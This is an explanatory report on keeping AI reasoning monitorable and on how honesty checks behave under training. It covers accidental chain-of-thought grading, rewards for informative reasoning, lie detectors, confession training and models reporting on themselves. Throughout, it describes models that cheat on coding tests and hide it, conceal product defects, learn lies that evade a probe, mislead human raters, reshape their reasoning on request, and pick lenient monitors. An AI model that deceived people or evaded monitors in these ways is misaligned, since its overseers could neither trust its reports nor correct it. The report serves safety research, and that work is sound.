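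An average score can hide declines in the areas that matter most. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, notes that Astra still scored almost perfectly, or close to Sol, on some tests, mostly those where a model has no reason to hide its thinking. Its scores fell mostly in areas such as destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. A developer who wants to catch sabotage should therefore give little weight to high scores on ordinary maths.

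### When the reward depends on the reasoning

Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding a model for clean-looking reasoning can teach it to hide misbehaviour instead of avoiding it. Leading developers therefore try not to reward or penalise the chain of thought directly. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accidentally graded it during training, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, wrote the review after OpenAI shared a draft of its investigation.

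Anthropic exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. At OpenAI, some of the language models that graded training attempts could read the reasoning as well as the result. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, such a grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. Anthropic's share was about five times as large, but the harm depends on how strongly the reasoning affected the graders' scores, so the shares alone don't show which model was harmed more.

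OpenAI found the problem with an automated system that scans training runs for such mistakes, then checked whether access to the reasoning had changed the grades and found no measurable effect. Monitorability scores stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected.

Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage, and says it removed about 80% of the concern the accident had raised. A large effect on the grades would have shown up, but a small one could still matter because the training runs were so large. Graders that can't see the reasoning disagree when their instructions differ slightly, so OpenAI's comparison could easily miss a 1% change caused by the reasoning. If the run involved ten trillion tokens (Redwood's guess), 1% of the affected 1.5% would still be 1.5 billion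 tokens. That may be more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability deteriorates.

Redwood also describes a kind of damage that the monitorability score would miss. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, or 15 in every million attempts overall, and the grader marks down only those. (The review's figure is ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its monitorability score, stayed the same. Redwood estimates perhaps a 3% chance that the accident suppressed evidence of this kind. Even then, a monitor could probably still detect harmful actions from the reasoning, but developers would have lost a warning about the model's goals.

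OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in further experiments. All but one had more affected samples than any released model, and the training didn't noticeably change the properties it targeted, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, but notes that training might affect rare admissions of bad goals differently, and would like OpenAI to test properties closer to such admissions.

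The conclusion also depends on trusting OpenAI. Redwood agrees with OpenAI's analysis overall, but says the evidence would be "absolutely not convincing" to someone who assumed that OpenAI had selected it to reassure readers. The size of the training run, for example, is commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't calculate how much pressure the reasoning was under.

Redwood warns against focusing too much on accidental grading, because other parts of training could do more harm. Developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, which may pass on unmonitorable reasoning. Rewarding only the final output can also change the reasoning that precedes it. Redwood worries more about developers' procedures. Its staff had written in response to Anthropic's mistakes that outsiders can't trust a company's safety assessments if the company can't be confident that training is going to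 plan.

### Rewarding informative reasoning

Leaving the chain of thought alone avoids one source of damage, but doesn't make it more useful to a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) train models to write more informative reasoning, without using a monitor during training. Earlier researchers had rewarded reasoning when a monitor judged the model correctly, with small and inconsistent gains. Unlike in a prover-verifier game, the model has no particular checker to persuade or outwit.

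The reward is based on conditional mutual information, which measures how much the chain of thought reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought z₁, …, zₙ, each followed by an output oᵢ. The reward for the i-th attempt is

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) · [ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln((1/n) · Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))],

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens and π(o | x, z) is the probability that the model writes output o after prompt x and reasoning z. The reward is high if the output is likely after its own reasoning but unlikely after the other attempts' reasoning.

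Suppose there are four attempts and the output is a single token. If the output's probability is 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of the other three attempts, the average is 0.35 and the reward is ln(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the probability is 0.8 after all four, the reward is 0, because a reader learns nothing from knowing which reasoning came before the output.

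Training on the average reward could improve the best reasoning while leaving the worst unchanged. Anwar and colleagues therefore cap the highest quarter of the rewards for each prompt, so that training depends mainly on the less informative attempts. This capped reward is R below.

A model could also earn the reward with a private code. For example, it could start its reasoning with "blue" whenever it was about to answer A. This would be very informative in the mathematical sense but useless to a monitor that didn't know the code. To discourage it, the full method maximises

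R(θ) subject to D(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the model's weights, π_ref is the model before this training, and D measures how much the outputs that follow a given reasoning text have changed. Since "blue" didn't lead to A in the original model, giving it that meaning uses up some of the allowance ε.

D is a χ² divergence. If the original model gives output o with probability q(o) after some reasoning and the new model gives it with probability p(o), the divergence is

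Σ (p(o) − q(o))² / q(o).

If reasoning originally led to A or B equally often, a shift to 75% A and 25% B gives a divergence of 0.25, and a shift to 100% A gives 1. The researchers mostly set ε to 0.5 or 1, so the limit discourages new codes but doesn't rule them out. They use the information reward to change how the model writes its reasoning, but apply the limit on D only to the output.

### Repairing compressed reasoning

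Reasoning costs money to produce, so developers sometimes train models to keep it short. Anwar and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. When all eight attempts at a question were correct, those longer than the median lost up to a full point, so the longest earned no more than a wrong answer.

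To measure the damage, they had another language model rate each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. The monitorability score is √(coverage × legibility), so a low rating on either lowers the whole score. On GPQA, the score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 steps of compression. On one multiple-choice question, the compressed model wrote only that many of the statements were false and that option H was true. After the repair, it went through each alternative before choosing H again.

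Training for informative reasoning, with ε = 1, recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability on GPQA and kept 80.2% of the token savings. If compression had shortened the reasoning from 700 tokens to 200, the repaired reasoning would be about 300 tokens long. The recovery was 60.8% when the researchers counted only the worst of four attempts at each question. The training recovered less on subjects it didn't cover, with 42.4% of the loss recovered on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and 23.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition.

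Two other language models also rated the repaired reasoning higher than the compressed reasoning, by nearly the same amount, so the result doesn't depend on a single judge. But rewarding the model just for writing more gave comparable results, so much of the gain on compressed models may come from length alone. The ratings are also a narrower measure than OpenAI's tests, since a complete and readable argument may still leave out the influence of a hint.

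The table gives task accuracy in percent, with ε = 1 for the trained models.

| Model | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.4 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| Original, trained for informative reasoning | 49.6 | 79.0 | 80.8 |
| Compressed | 44.3 | 75.5 | 58.8 |
| Compressed, trained for informative reasoning | 46.6 | 76.7 | 64.2 |

Compression lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, and the new training recovered part of the loss. The training changed the original model's accuracy only slightly, raising it on some benchmarks and lowering it on others, so there is no sign that it made the model less capable at the same task. The drawback was longer reasoning. On GPQA, the original model's average rose from 71 sentences to 115.

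The limit on changes to the output seems essential. Without it, the compressed model's accuracy on GPQA fell to 27.4%, its reasoning was nearly four times as long, and its monitorability score was lower.

### Revelation and replacement

Monitorability can improve in two ways. In revelation, the model behaves as before, but its reasoning now shows what it is doing. In replacement, the model reasons differently and so behaves differently. The method doesn't favour either, because it limits what can follow a given text but not which text the model writes.

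Anwar and colleagues tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and conceal it. It wrote programs that passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones, and its reasoning often described a general solution that the program didn't contain. The table compares this model with four versions of it, each trained further in a different way. Cheating and correct programs are percentages of all attempts, recall is the percentage of cheating attempts that the monitor detected, and false alarms are the percentage of non-cheating attempts that it flagged.

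| Further training | Cheating | Correct | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Full method | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Without the limit on outputs | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
| Without the cap on high rewards | 25.6 | 34.0 | 47.7 | 13.8 |
| Reward for length only | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The full method raised the monitor's recall from 1.4% to 37.4% with few false alarms. On OpenAI's metric, the increase was from 0.01 to about 0.36. Longer reasoning explains little of this gain, because the model trained only to write more produced reasoning of about the same length, and the monitor caught just 3.9% of its cheating.

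Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all attempts before the training to about 17% afterwards, mostly because the model cheated less. That change alone would have lowered the share to 26%, even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of cheating. The researchers confirmed this by swapping reasoning texts between the two versions of the model. The gain came mainly from the trained version writing reasoning that the old version would also have turned into correct code. This is a good outcome, but the monitor still misses nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating, so a developer couldn't rely on it alone.

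Detection improved more in a second experiment. Training on made-up documents had taught a version of GPT-OSS-120B to hide product defects from customers. The documents also described a monitor that looked for such concealment. The new training reduced the share of replies that denied a defect from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share of denials that the monitor caught rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. Undetected denials fell from about 34% of replies to under 2%. However, the model still denied defects far more often than it had before training on the documents, when the rate was 0.7%.

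Researchers had deliberately taught both models to conceal things, and such models may be easier to repair than one that became hard to monitor over a long commercial training run. Anwar and colleagues therefore also trained an ordinary 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on three sets of harmful requests. The monitors had to predict from part of the reasoning whether the answer would be safe. On HarmBench, one monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, while unsafe answers fell from 25.7% to 19.0%. On SORRY-Bench, the share of unsafe answers hardly changed, but balanced accuracy still rose from 64.5% to 69.8%, which is harder to explain by better behaviour alone.

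They also examined whether the model had started copying its final answer into its reasoning, which would be an easy way to earn the reward. Removing the copied answers hardly changed the results. There is weaker evidence that more of the reasoning now affected the answer. On GPQA, the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly changed the answer's probability rose from 41.9% to 45.5% in the original model, well within the margin of error.

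Anwar and colleagues haven't yet shown that these gains last through further training or hold when a model tries to evade monitoring. Extending the method to agents that take many steps would also take a lot of compute, because it scores each output against several alternative chains of thought.

### Models that reason less and control it more

Preserving monitorability may require more than avoiding mistakes in training, as GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning that omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs, and says Astra more often writes almost no reasoning. On several tests, the gap largely closed when the researchers compared reasoning of the same length. Astra remained harder to monitor on two others, about destructive actions and patients' opinions.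 In those tests, the intervention shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them on grounds that appeared independent of the intervention.

Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often cited the information that had influenced them. But monitors that saw both the actions and the reasoning generally did worse with Astra.

Astra has far more control over what it writes in its reasoning than Sol or GPT-5.5 Thinking. Researchers measure this with CoT-Control, which gives a model a problem and an instruction about its chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. High scores are a warning sign because a model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide it. When OpenAI studied this in March 2026, models struggled to follow such instructions. By September, among chains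 of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a desk, as instructed, and still answered an unrelated history question correctly.

Length complicates these comparisons, because a short text has fewer chances to break a rule. Anwar and colleagues found that compression raised their model's compliance from 3.2% to 9.1%, or to about 6.1% after adjusting for length. After their own training, the adjusted figure was 6.0% with the stricter limit and 7.0% with the looser one, so the training doesn't seem to have taught the model much additional control.

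The UK AI Security Institute tested how much Astra can do without written reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. If the estimate is roughly right, a monitor that reads only written reasoning will miss many tasks that models used to need written reasoning to do.

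OpenAI staff attribute the decline to greater intelligence, not to pressure on the chain of thought or a change in the network's design. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this probably doesn't explain the whole decline, which is larger than earlier trends would predict. It also notes that Astra uses a small amount of recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more thinking without writing it down, though OpenAI believes the effect so far is minimal. The public evidence doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Greater intelligence would be the more worrying explanation, because developers can undo a design choice but are unlikely to give up capability.

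The trend seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. According to its system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, the model was better than its predecessor in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had said in September that it would not accept further decline past a certain limit without new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations.

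## When passing the check stops showing honesty

Developers can't observe honesty directly, so they look for signs that tend to accompany dishonesty, such as an admission in the chain of thought or a pattern in the network's activations. Training a model to pass such a check can remove these signs without making the model honest.

### What honesty means here

Here, a model counts as honest if it does not assert anything it represents as false. Suppose an online shop's chatbot has a record showing that a parcel will arrive on Friday. If it tells the customer Wednesday, it is dishonest, even if the parcel does arrive on Wednesday. If it says Friday and the record is wrong, it is honest but inaccurate.

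Honesty also differs from legibility and monitorability. An honest solution can be too dense for anyone to check. And a model can be easy to monitor but dishonest, for example if it plans in its chain of thought to give a customer a false date and then does so.

This definition is narrow. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) argues that honesty covers more than the truth of what someone asserts. For example, the chatbot could mislead the customer by saying only that parcels usually take two days, which may well be true.

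The narrow definition is easier to test. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a dataset in which a reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. Anthropic similarly describes deception as stating something the model "privately knows to be false". Both definitions exclude honest mistakes. But a lie told on instruction may leave different traces in the network from a lie that training has rewarded, so a detector trained on instructed lies could miss the others.

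### The argument and a worked example

The worry about training on a check has four steps:

1. Training favours outputs that pass the check.
2. A model can pass a check on signs of honesty either by being honest or by losing the signs of dishonesty.
3. Losing the signs is sometimes the easier change for training to make.
4. Passing the check is therefore weaker evidence of honesty after training than before.

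Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 800 honest and 200 dishonest, and a detector passes 95% of the honest answers and 10% of the dishonest ones. Then 760 honest and 20 dishonest answers pass, so an answer that passes has a 97.4% chance of being honest, compared with 80% for an answer picked at random.

The developers now train the model to pass the check. The table shows three possible results. Honest answers still pass 95% of the time, but any dishonest answers that remain now pass 90% of the time.

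| Result | Honest answers | Dishonest answers | Honest passes | Dishonest passes | Flagged answers | Honest share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 800 | 200 | 760 | 20 | 220 | 97.4% |
| All answers become honest | 1,000 | 0 | 950 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| Dishonest answers only learn to pass | 800 | 200 | 760 | 180 | 60 | 80.9% |
| Half become honest, half learn to pass | 900 | 100 | 855 | 90 | 55 | 90.5% |

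By Bayes' rule, the odds that a passing answer is honest equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the pass rate of honest answers divided by that of dishonest ones. Before training, the prior odds are 4 to 1 and the ratio is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, so a pass raises the odds to 38 to 1. If training raises the pass rate of dishonest answers to 0.90, the ratio falls to 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and developers learn almost nothing from a pass.

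The number of flagged answers drops from 220 to between 50 and 60 in all three cases, so the developers can't tell from the detector which case they are in. In the mixed case, the model is dishonest half as often, but the detector now misses 90 dishonest answers instead of 20. To tell the cases apart, the developers need evidence that wasn't used in training, such as an expert's check of a random sample.

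### Proofs and learned detectors

The argument doesn't apply to a sound proof of the exact property developers want. But nobody has a formal definition of "what the model represents as false" that a proof tool could use, so checks on honesty rely on people, other models or learned detectors.

A common learned detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's activations. It learns from labelled examples and can pick up anything that separates them, including differences in wording that have little to do with lying. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* also tests a probe on types of lie not in its training data, to find out whether it detects lying in general.

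The first step of the argument also has exceptions, because some methods don't reward passing a check. For instance, Anwar and colleagues train for informative reasoning without a monitor. When a method does reward passing, it is still unknown whether a model will more easily learn to be honest or to evade the detector, and only experiments can answer that.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, add a lie detector to training. They imagine a company with expensive labellers, who notice deception, and cheap ones, who miss it and so prefer deceptive answers. The detector flags suspicious answers for the expensive labellers to review.

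The researchers used language models to generate about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful answer and one deceptive answer, meaning one that directly contradicts information in the conversation. In one conversation, an app's internal log shows that the app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

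They trained a simple probe on 5% of the examples, using activations from a middle layer of the network, and used it to help label the rest. A formula stood in for the human labellers. It gave

- +2 to a lie that the detector missed,
- +1 to a truthful answer,
- −1 to a lie that the detector caught.

The preference labels were drawn at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to win. An undetected lie beat the truthful answer about 73% of the time. The formula implies that a detected lie would win about 12% of the time, though the paper gives 5%. The researchers then trained language models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on these preferences.

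If the detector catches 57% of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately averages 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 × 1 = 0.29 points per lie, well below the 1 point for telling the truth. Lying at random scores higher than telling the truth only if the detector catches less than a third of lies. With a better detector, the model has to find the particular lies that the detector misses in order to gain from lying.

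Whether it found them depended heavily on the training method. Cundy and Gleave compared GRPO with DPO. In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from their scores. In DPO, the model learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. The table gives three of their results.

| Training method | Lies the detector catches in the dataset | Lies among the trained model's answers |
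|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying jumped to more than 85% of the trained model's answers when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. With DPO, lying rose gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracy. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. GRPO lets the model try many answers and discover which lies earn a high score, while a model trained with DPO sees only one lie per prompt and mostly learns how often lies are preferred overall.

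With GRPO, honesty also depended on regularisation, in this case a KL penalty that lowers the reward as the model moves away from a reference model. Developers usually think of this penalty as a way to keep text fluent. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought the rate close to zero. With a detector that caught about 91%, the penalty's strength mattered much less.

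The detector always read the activations of the original model, even when judging the trained model's answers, so the trained model could evade it only by changing what it wrote, not by changing its own internals. Almost all the answers from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the detector's threshold, which made the detector's verdicts almost useless. But many of those answers still scored well above truthful ones. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

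This is strong evidence that evading detection can be easier than being honest, but not that it usually is. Cundy and Gleave deliberately set a higher reward for an undetected lie than for the truth, and their dataset had no measure of helpfulness that an honest model could improve instead. They used one artificial dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o counted the lies (it agreed with people 91% of the time). They found no clear trend with model size. Detectors tend to work better on larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn how to evade them.

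### When the detector survived

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had a better outcome using probes to reduce hallucinations, or claims that a model makes up. Working at the interpretability company Goodfire, they trained probes on Gemma-3-12B-IT to find doubtful claims. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each one. Two more probes scored its retractions and corrections, and these scores became part of the reward.

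The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Most of this came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, which also made it more careful in what followed. Without these interventions, the trained model hallucinated 10% less than the original. It made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it hadn't simply become vaguer.

The reward probes also kept working. When Prasad and colleagues used them to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections, the success rate was essentially the same whether the probes read the original model's activations or the trained model's. During training, the probes had read only a frozen copy of the original model. The researchers believe this precaution worked, but say further training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

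But the lie detector in Cundy and Gleave's experiment also read a frozen model, so freezing can't be the whole explanation. The incentives also differed, because the Goodfire experiment gave the model no extra reward for an undetected false claim, and the model could earn the reward directly by correcting a mistake. Goodfire's training also lasted only 360 steps. And a hallucination is often an honest mistake, so the result is better evidence about accuracy than about deliberate deception.

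### Persuasive mistakes and human approval

People can also be the detector, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the predictions become the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

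"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" describes an experiment with two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained to answer questions about long stories and the other to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to check each story answer and ten to check each program. After RLHF, they approved more answers, but the models were hardly more accurate. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model made for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general one. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The wrong story answers came with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence, and the faulty programs passed the few tests that evaluators had time to write.

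Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed how far this finding applies to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they reported what they consider major bugs in the code. The training program cut the stories so short that the model usually couldn't have known the right answer, and the reward model didn't see the story. When they corrected these problems in one experiment and also switched to a newer model, accuracy rose to over 70% and the apparent reward for misleading answers disappeared. They did not repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues replied that the missing text was meant to imitate hurried judges who can't read everything, and that many developers also have to shorten their inputs.

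The experiment is still a useful historical example of approval diverging from correctness, but the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a well-run training process. It also doesn't show dishonesty in the sense used here. A model that has read only a tenth of a story may not know that its answer is wrong. If the RLHF model also didn't represent its programs as faulty, that could help explain why a probe that detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly did no better than chance on the model's faulty ones.

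### Paying a model to confess

Another approach rewards a model for admitting what it did wrong. In December 2025, Joglekar, Chen, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions and goals for the answer, assesses how well the answer met them, and notes anything unclear (*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*). A grading model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.

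The confession's score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a programming task and admits it can earn full marks for the confession without losing any reward for the cheating. According to the ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained confessions in about a quarter of the episodes, using different examples from those that trained the model's other abilities.

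In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour. The table shows results for five hallucination tests, as shares of all responses. The published summary leaves 4.7% of responses unexplained.

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures imply that the model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed after about 21% of the answers that had none. Only about 6% of the responses without a confession contained a hallucination, compared with 44% of all the responses in the table. The model still hallucinated often, but its confessions made the hallucinations easier to find.

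Quartz reports that, overall, the model failed to confess in about 4.4% of the cases in which it broke the rules. Quartz may have misread a figure that was a share of all runs, as the 2.9% above is in the summary. If so, the model failed to confess to more than 4.4% of its violations.

The separate reward removes the obvious reason to hide misbehaviour, but the check must still be reliable. The grader is a language model, so a confession that leaves out a violation the grader can't detect will still score well. A model also can't confess to something it doesn't recognise as wrong. The ML Safety Newsletter reports that every observed failure to confess came from confusion rather than deliberate concealment. This is encouraging, but deliberate concealment would also be the hardest kind of failure to recognise.

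Developers may be tempted to punish the misbehaviour that a model confesses to. That would bring back the original incentive to hide misbehaviour, since the model could avoid punishment either by behaving better or by confessing less. The newsletter warns that confessions, like other monitoring tools, could stop working if developers used them this way.

Confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, so it could in principle affect the answers too. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains an adapter to do the honest reporting. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training it can't change that answer. But the reports can still be false, and the adapter still has to learn from examples in which someone knows what went wrong.

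Models also confess to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits they hadn't been trained to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions about four such traits, while two Qwen models did so on 0–2.5%. With only 40 questions per trait, the rates are uncertain, but the difference is large. The same confession can therefore be much stronger evidence from one model than from another.

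### Whether models report themselves unprompted

OpenAI's model confessed when asked. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) instead studied whether models would report themselves while still working on a task. They gave four open models tools for contacting an AI or human monitor and told them to use these when necessary. The tasks came from OpenAI's monitorability tests and tempted the models to follow a misleading hint, use a leaked answer or tailor advice to a personal attribute such as age. GPT-5 read each complete session and judged whether the model had misbehaved.

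When reporting was optional, the models made about 16 reports for every 100 cases that warranted one. That rose to 87 when the instructions required at least one tool call, and to 147 when the models' evaluation depended on a call. Some of these reports were unwarranted, and even the 16 may include false alarms.

Golchin and Wetter state that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour. They probably mean the severity the models gave in their reports, because in one of the paper's examples a model reports a case as low severity when GPT-5 rated it high. A developer who sorted reports by severity would have put that case near the bottom.

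Most of the models also preferred the AI monitor to the human one. When the researchers offered three ranks of human reviewer, the models mostly chose between the AI and the junior reviewer, and almost never contacted the most senior one. Golchin and Wetter conclude that the models look for the most lenient monitor. That may be right, but an employee who thought a problem was minor would also take it to a junior colleague first. The models' main fault could be underestimating how serious their behaviour is.

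A similar doubt applies to the 16%. Golchin and Wetter interpret it as unwillingness because the models are good at using tools. But a model that knows how to send a report may still be unable to tell when a hint has changed its answer. The study is therefore better evidence of what developers can expect from these models than of why the models don't report hints.

The low reporting rate doesn't contradict the OpenAI results. Golchin and Wetter used different models and different kinds of misbehaviour, and did not train the models to report. OpenAI also required its model to write a confession every time, rather than leaving reporting optional. Golchin and Wetter cite work by Lee and colleagues, who trained agents to report their own scheming through a tool and found that this reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did. Developers seem to have to train models to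 report their own misbehaviour, and would then need to check that the reports stay accurate.

### Which detectors to keep out of training

Some AI safety writers want to keep detectors out of training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 warning that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability" and Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". They worry that such training will hide misbehaviour from developers where they most need to see it.

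A detector that isn't used in training can still make released models more likely to be honest, because developers can discard the models that fail. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of a developer's training recipes produce an honest model, and that a detector passes 90% of honest models and 20% of dishonest ones. If the developer discards every model that fails and tries another recipe, a model that passes has a 66% chance of being honest (0.27/(0.27 + 0.14)). If the developer instead trains every model until it passes, and the dishonest ones all learn to evade the detector, the chance stays at 30%.

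Discarding models that fail the check keeps the detector informative because no model's weights change in response to the detector's results. But training a large model again is expensive, and discarding models doesn't help if all the training recipes fail for the same reason. Developers who adjust their recipes after each failure are also slowly fitting them to the detector, though they make far fewer adjustments than training does.

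*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for using some detectors in training and holding others back. Ordinary training already relies on imperfect measures of good behaviour, such as a human or AI judge's opinion of an answer, and the post considers current models fairly well aligned as a result. On this view, banning detectors from training would give up a useful way to correct behaviour that is hard to specify. The post acknowledges that training against detectors also partly rewards hidden misbehaviour, which it calls very dangerous, but tentatively suggests that such training may be safe if the detectors are strong and varied enough.

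Steven Byrnes takes a middle position in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about the straightforward version of this training for language models, but wants researchers to study other forms. His example is the human brain, which he thinks rewards us not only for what we see but also for what we believe, such as that a distant friend is happy.

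Both policies require some detectors that are never used in training. They differ on whether training on the others improves behaviour enough to justify the lost information. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that it can if the detector catches more than 90% of lies, the training method involves little exploration, and the model stays close to an honest reference model. Cundy and Gleave also recommend using a separate monitor to check whether the model has adapted to the detector used in training. Reinforcement learning on leading models tends to involve a lot of exploration and a weak KL penalty, which strengthens the case for keeping detectors out of their training.

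Keeping a detector out of training protects it only if it relies on different signs from those used in training. Two probes trained on the same examples and the same layer will probably miss the same lies. A probe, a reader of the chain of thought and an expert with access to the facts are less likely to fail together. Anthropic similarly separates its benchmarks for alignment failures, using one set to improve a model and holding out another to test it. The held-out set stays informative for longer if developers consult it rarely, because each time they choose a model by its results, they favour models that happen to do well on that set.

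## Whether the capability penalty is unavoidable

A network trained for checkability can score lower than an ordinary one for four reasons. The best checkable network may be worse than the best network of any kind. A good checkable network may exist, but training may fail to find it. It may need more compute, a larger size or more data. Or the comparison may be unfair because one network was poorly tuned or the baseline was misleading. Only the first reason would make the penalty unavoidable, and even then only for a particular checker and property.

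### What would tell the causes apart

| Cause of the penalty | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The best checkable network is worse | A proof that no network of the permitted kind can do better |
| Training misses a good network | A better network with the same architecture, from another training method or built by hand |
| A good network needs more resources | A gap that shrinks as width, compute or data grows |
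| The comparison is unfair | A gap that shrinks when both sides get equal tuning and a matching baseline |

No number of failed training runs can establish that the capability penalty is unavoidable, because a single network that is both more capable and easier to check would refute the supposed limit.

In certified training, the last three causes all seem to contribute. Retuning CROWN-IBP improved it considerably, and wider networks also did better. De Palma trained the same seven-layer network six times with a teacher and six times without. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised average clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The architecture could therefore do better than it did without a teacher. At 8/255, the teacher added a point of clean accuracy but hardly changed certified accuracy, and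 De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit there.

The measured penalty can depend as much on the choice of baseline as on the training method. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust classifiers' clean accuracy was on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary model, but only 7.6 points below that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet at 4/255, the gaps were 17.9 and 8.5 points. Bunzel could match the exact architecture for only 41 of the CIFAR-10 models, but their average gap was similar, at 7.9 points. On CIFAR-10, robust training itself lowers a given architecture's clean accuracy by about 8 points, though a developer who chooses a typical robust model over the best ordinary one gives up 12.

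### What interval bounds can certify

Theory can address the first cause directly, and interval bounds have received the most attention. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that relying on these bounds does not rule out accurate networks. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ above 0. There is then a ReLU network whose interval bounds satisfy, for every box B in the region,

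[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ (interval bounds on B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

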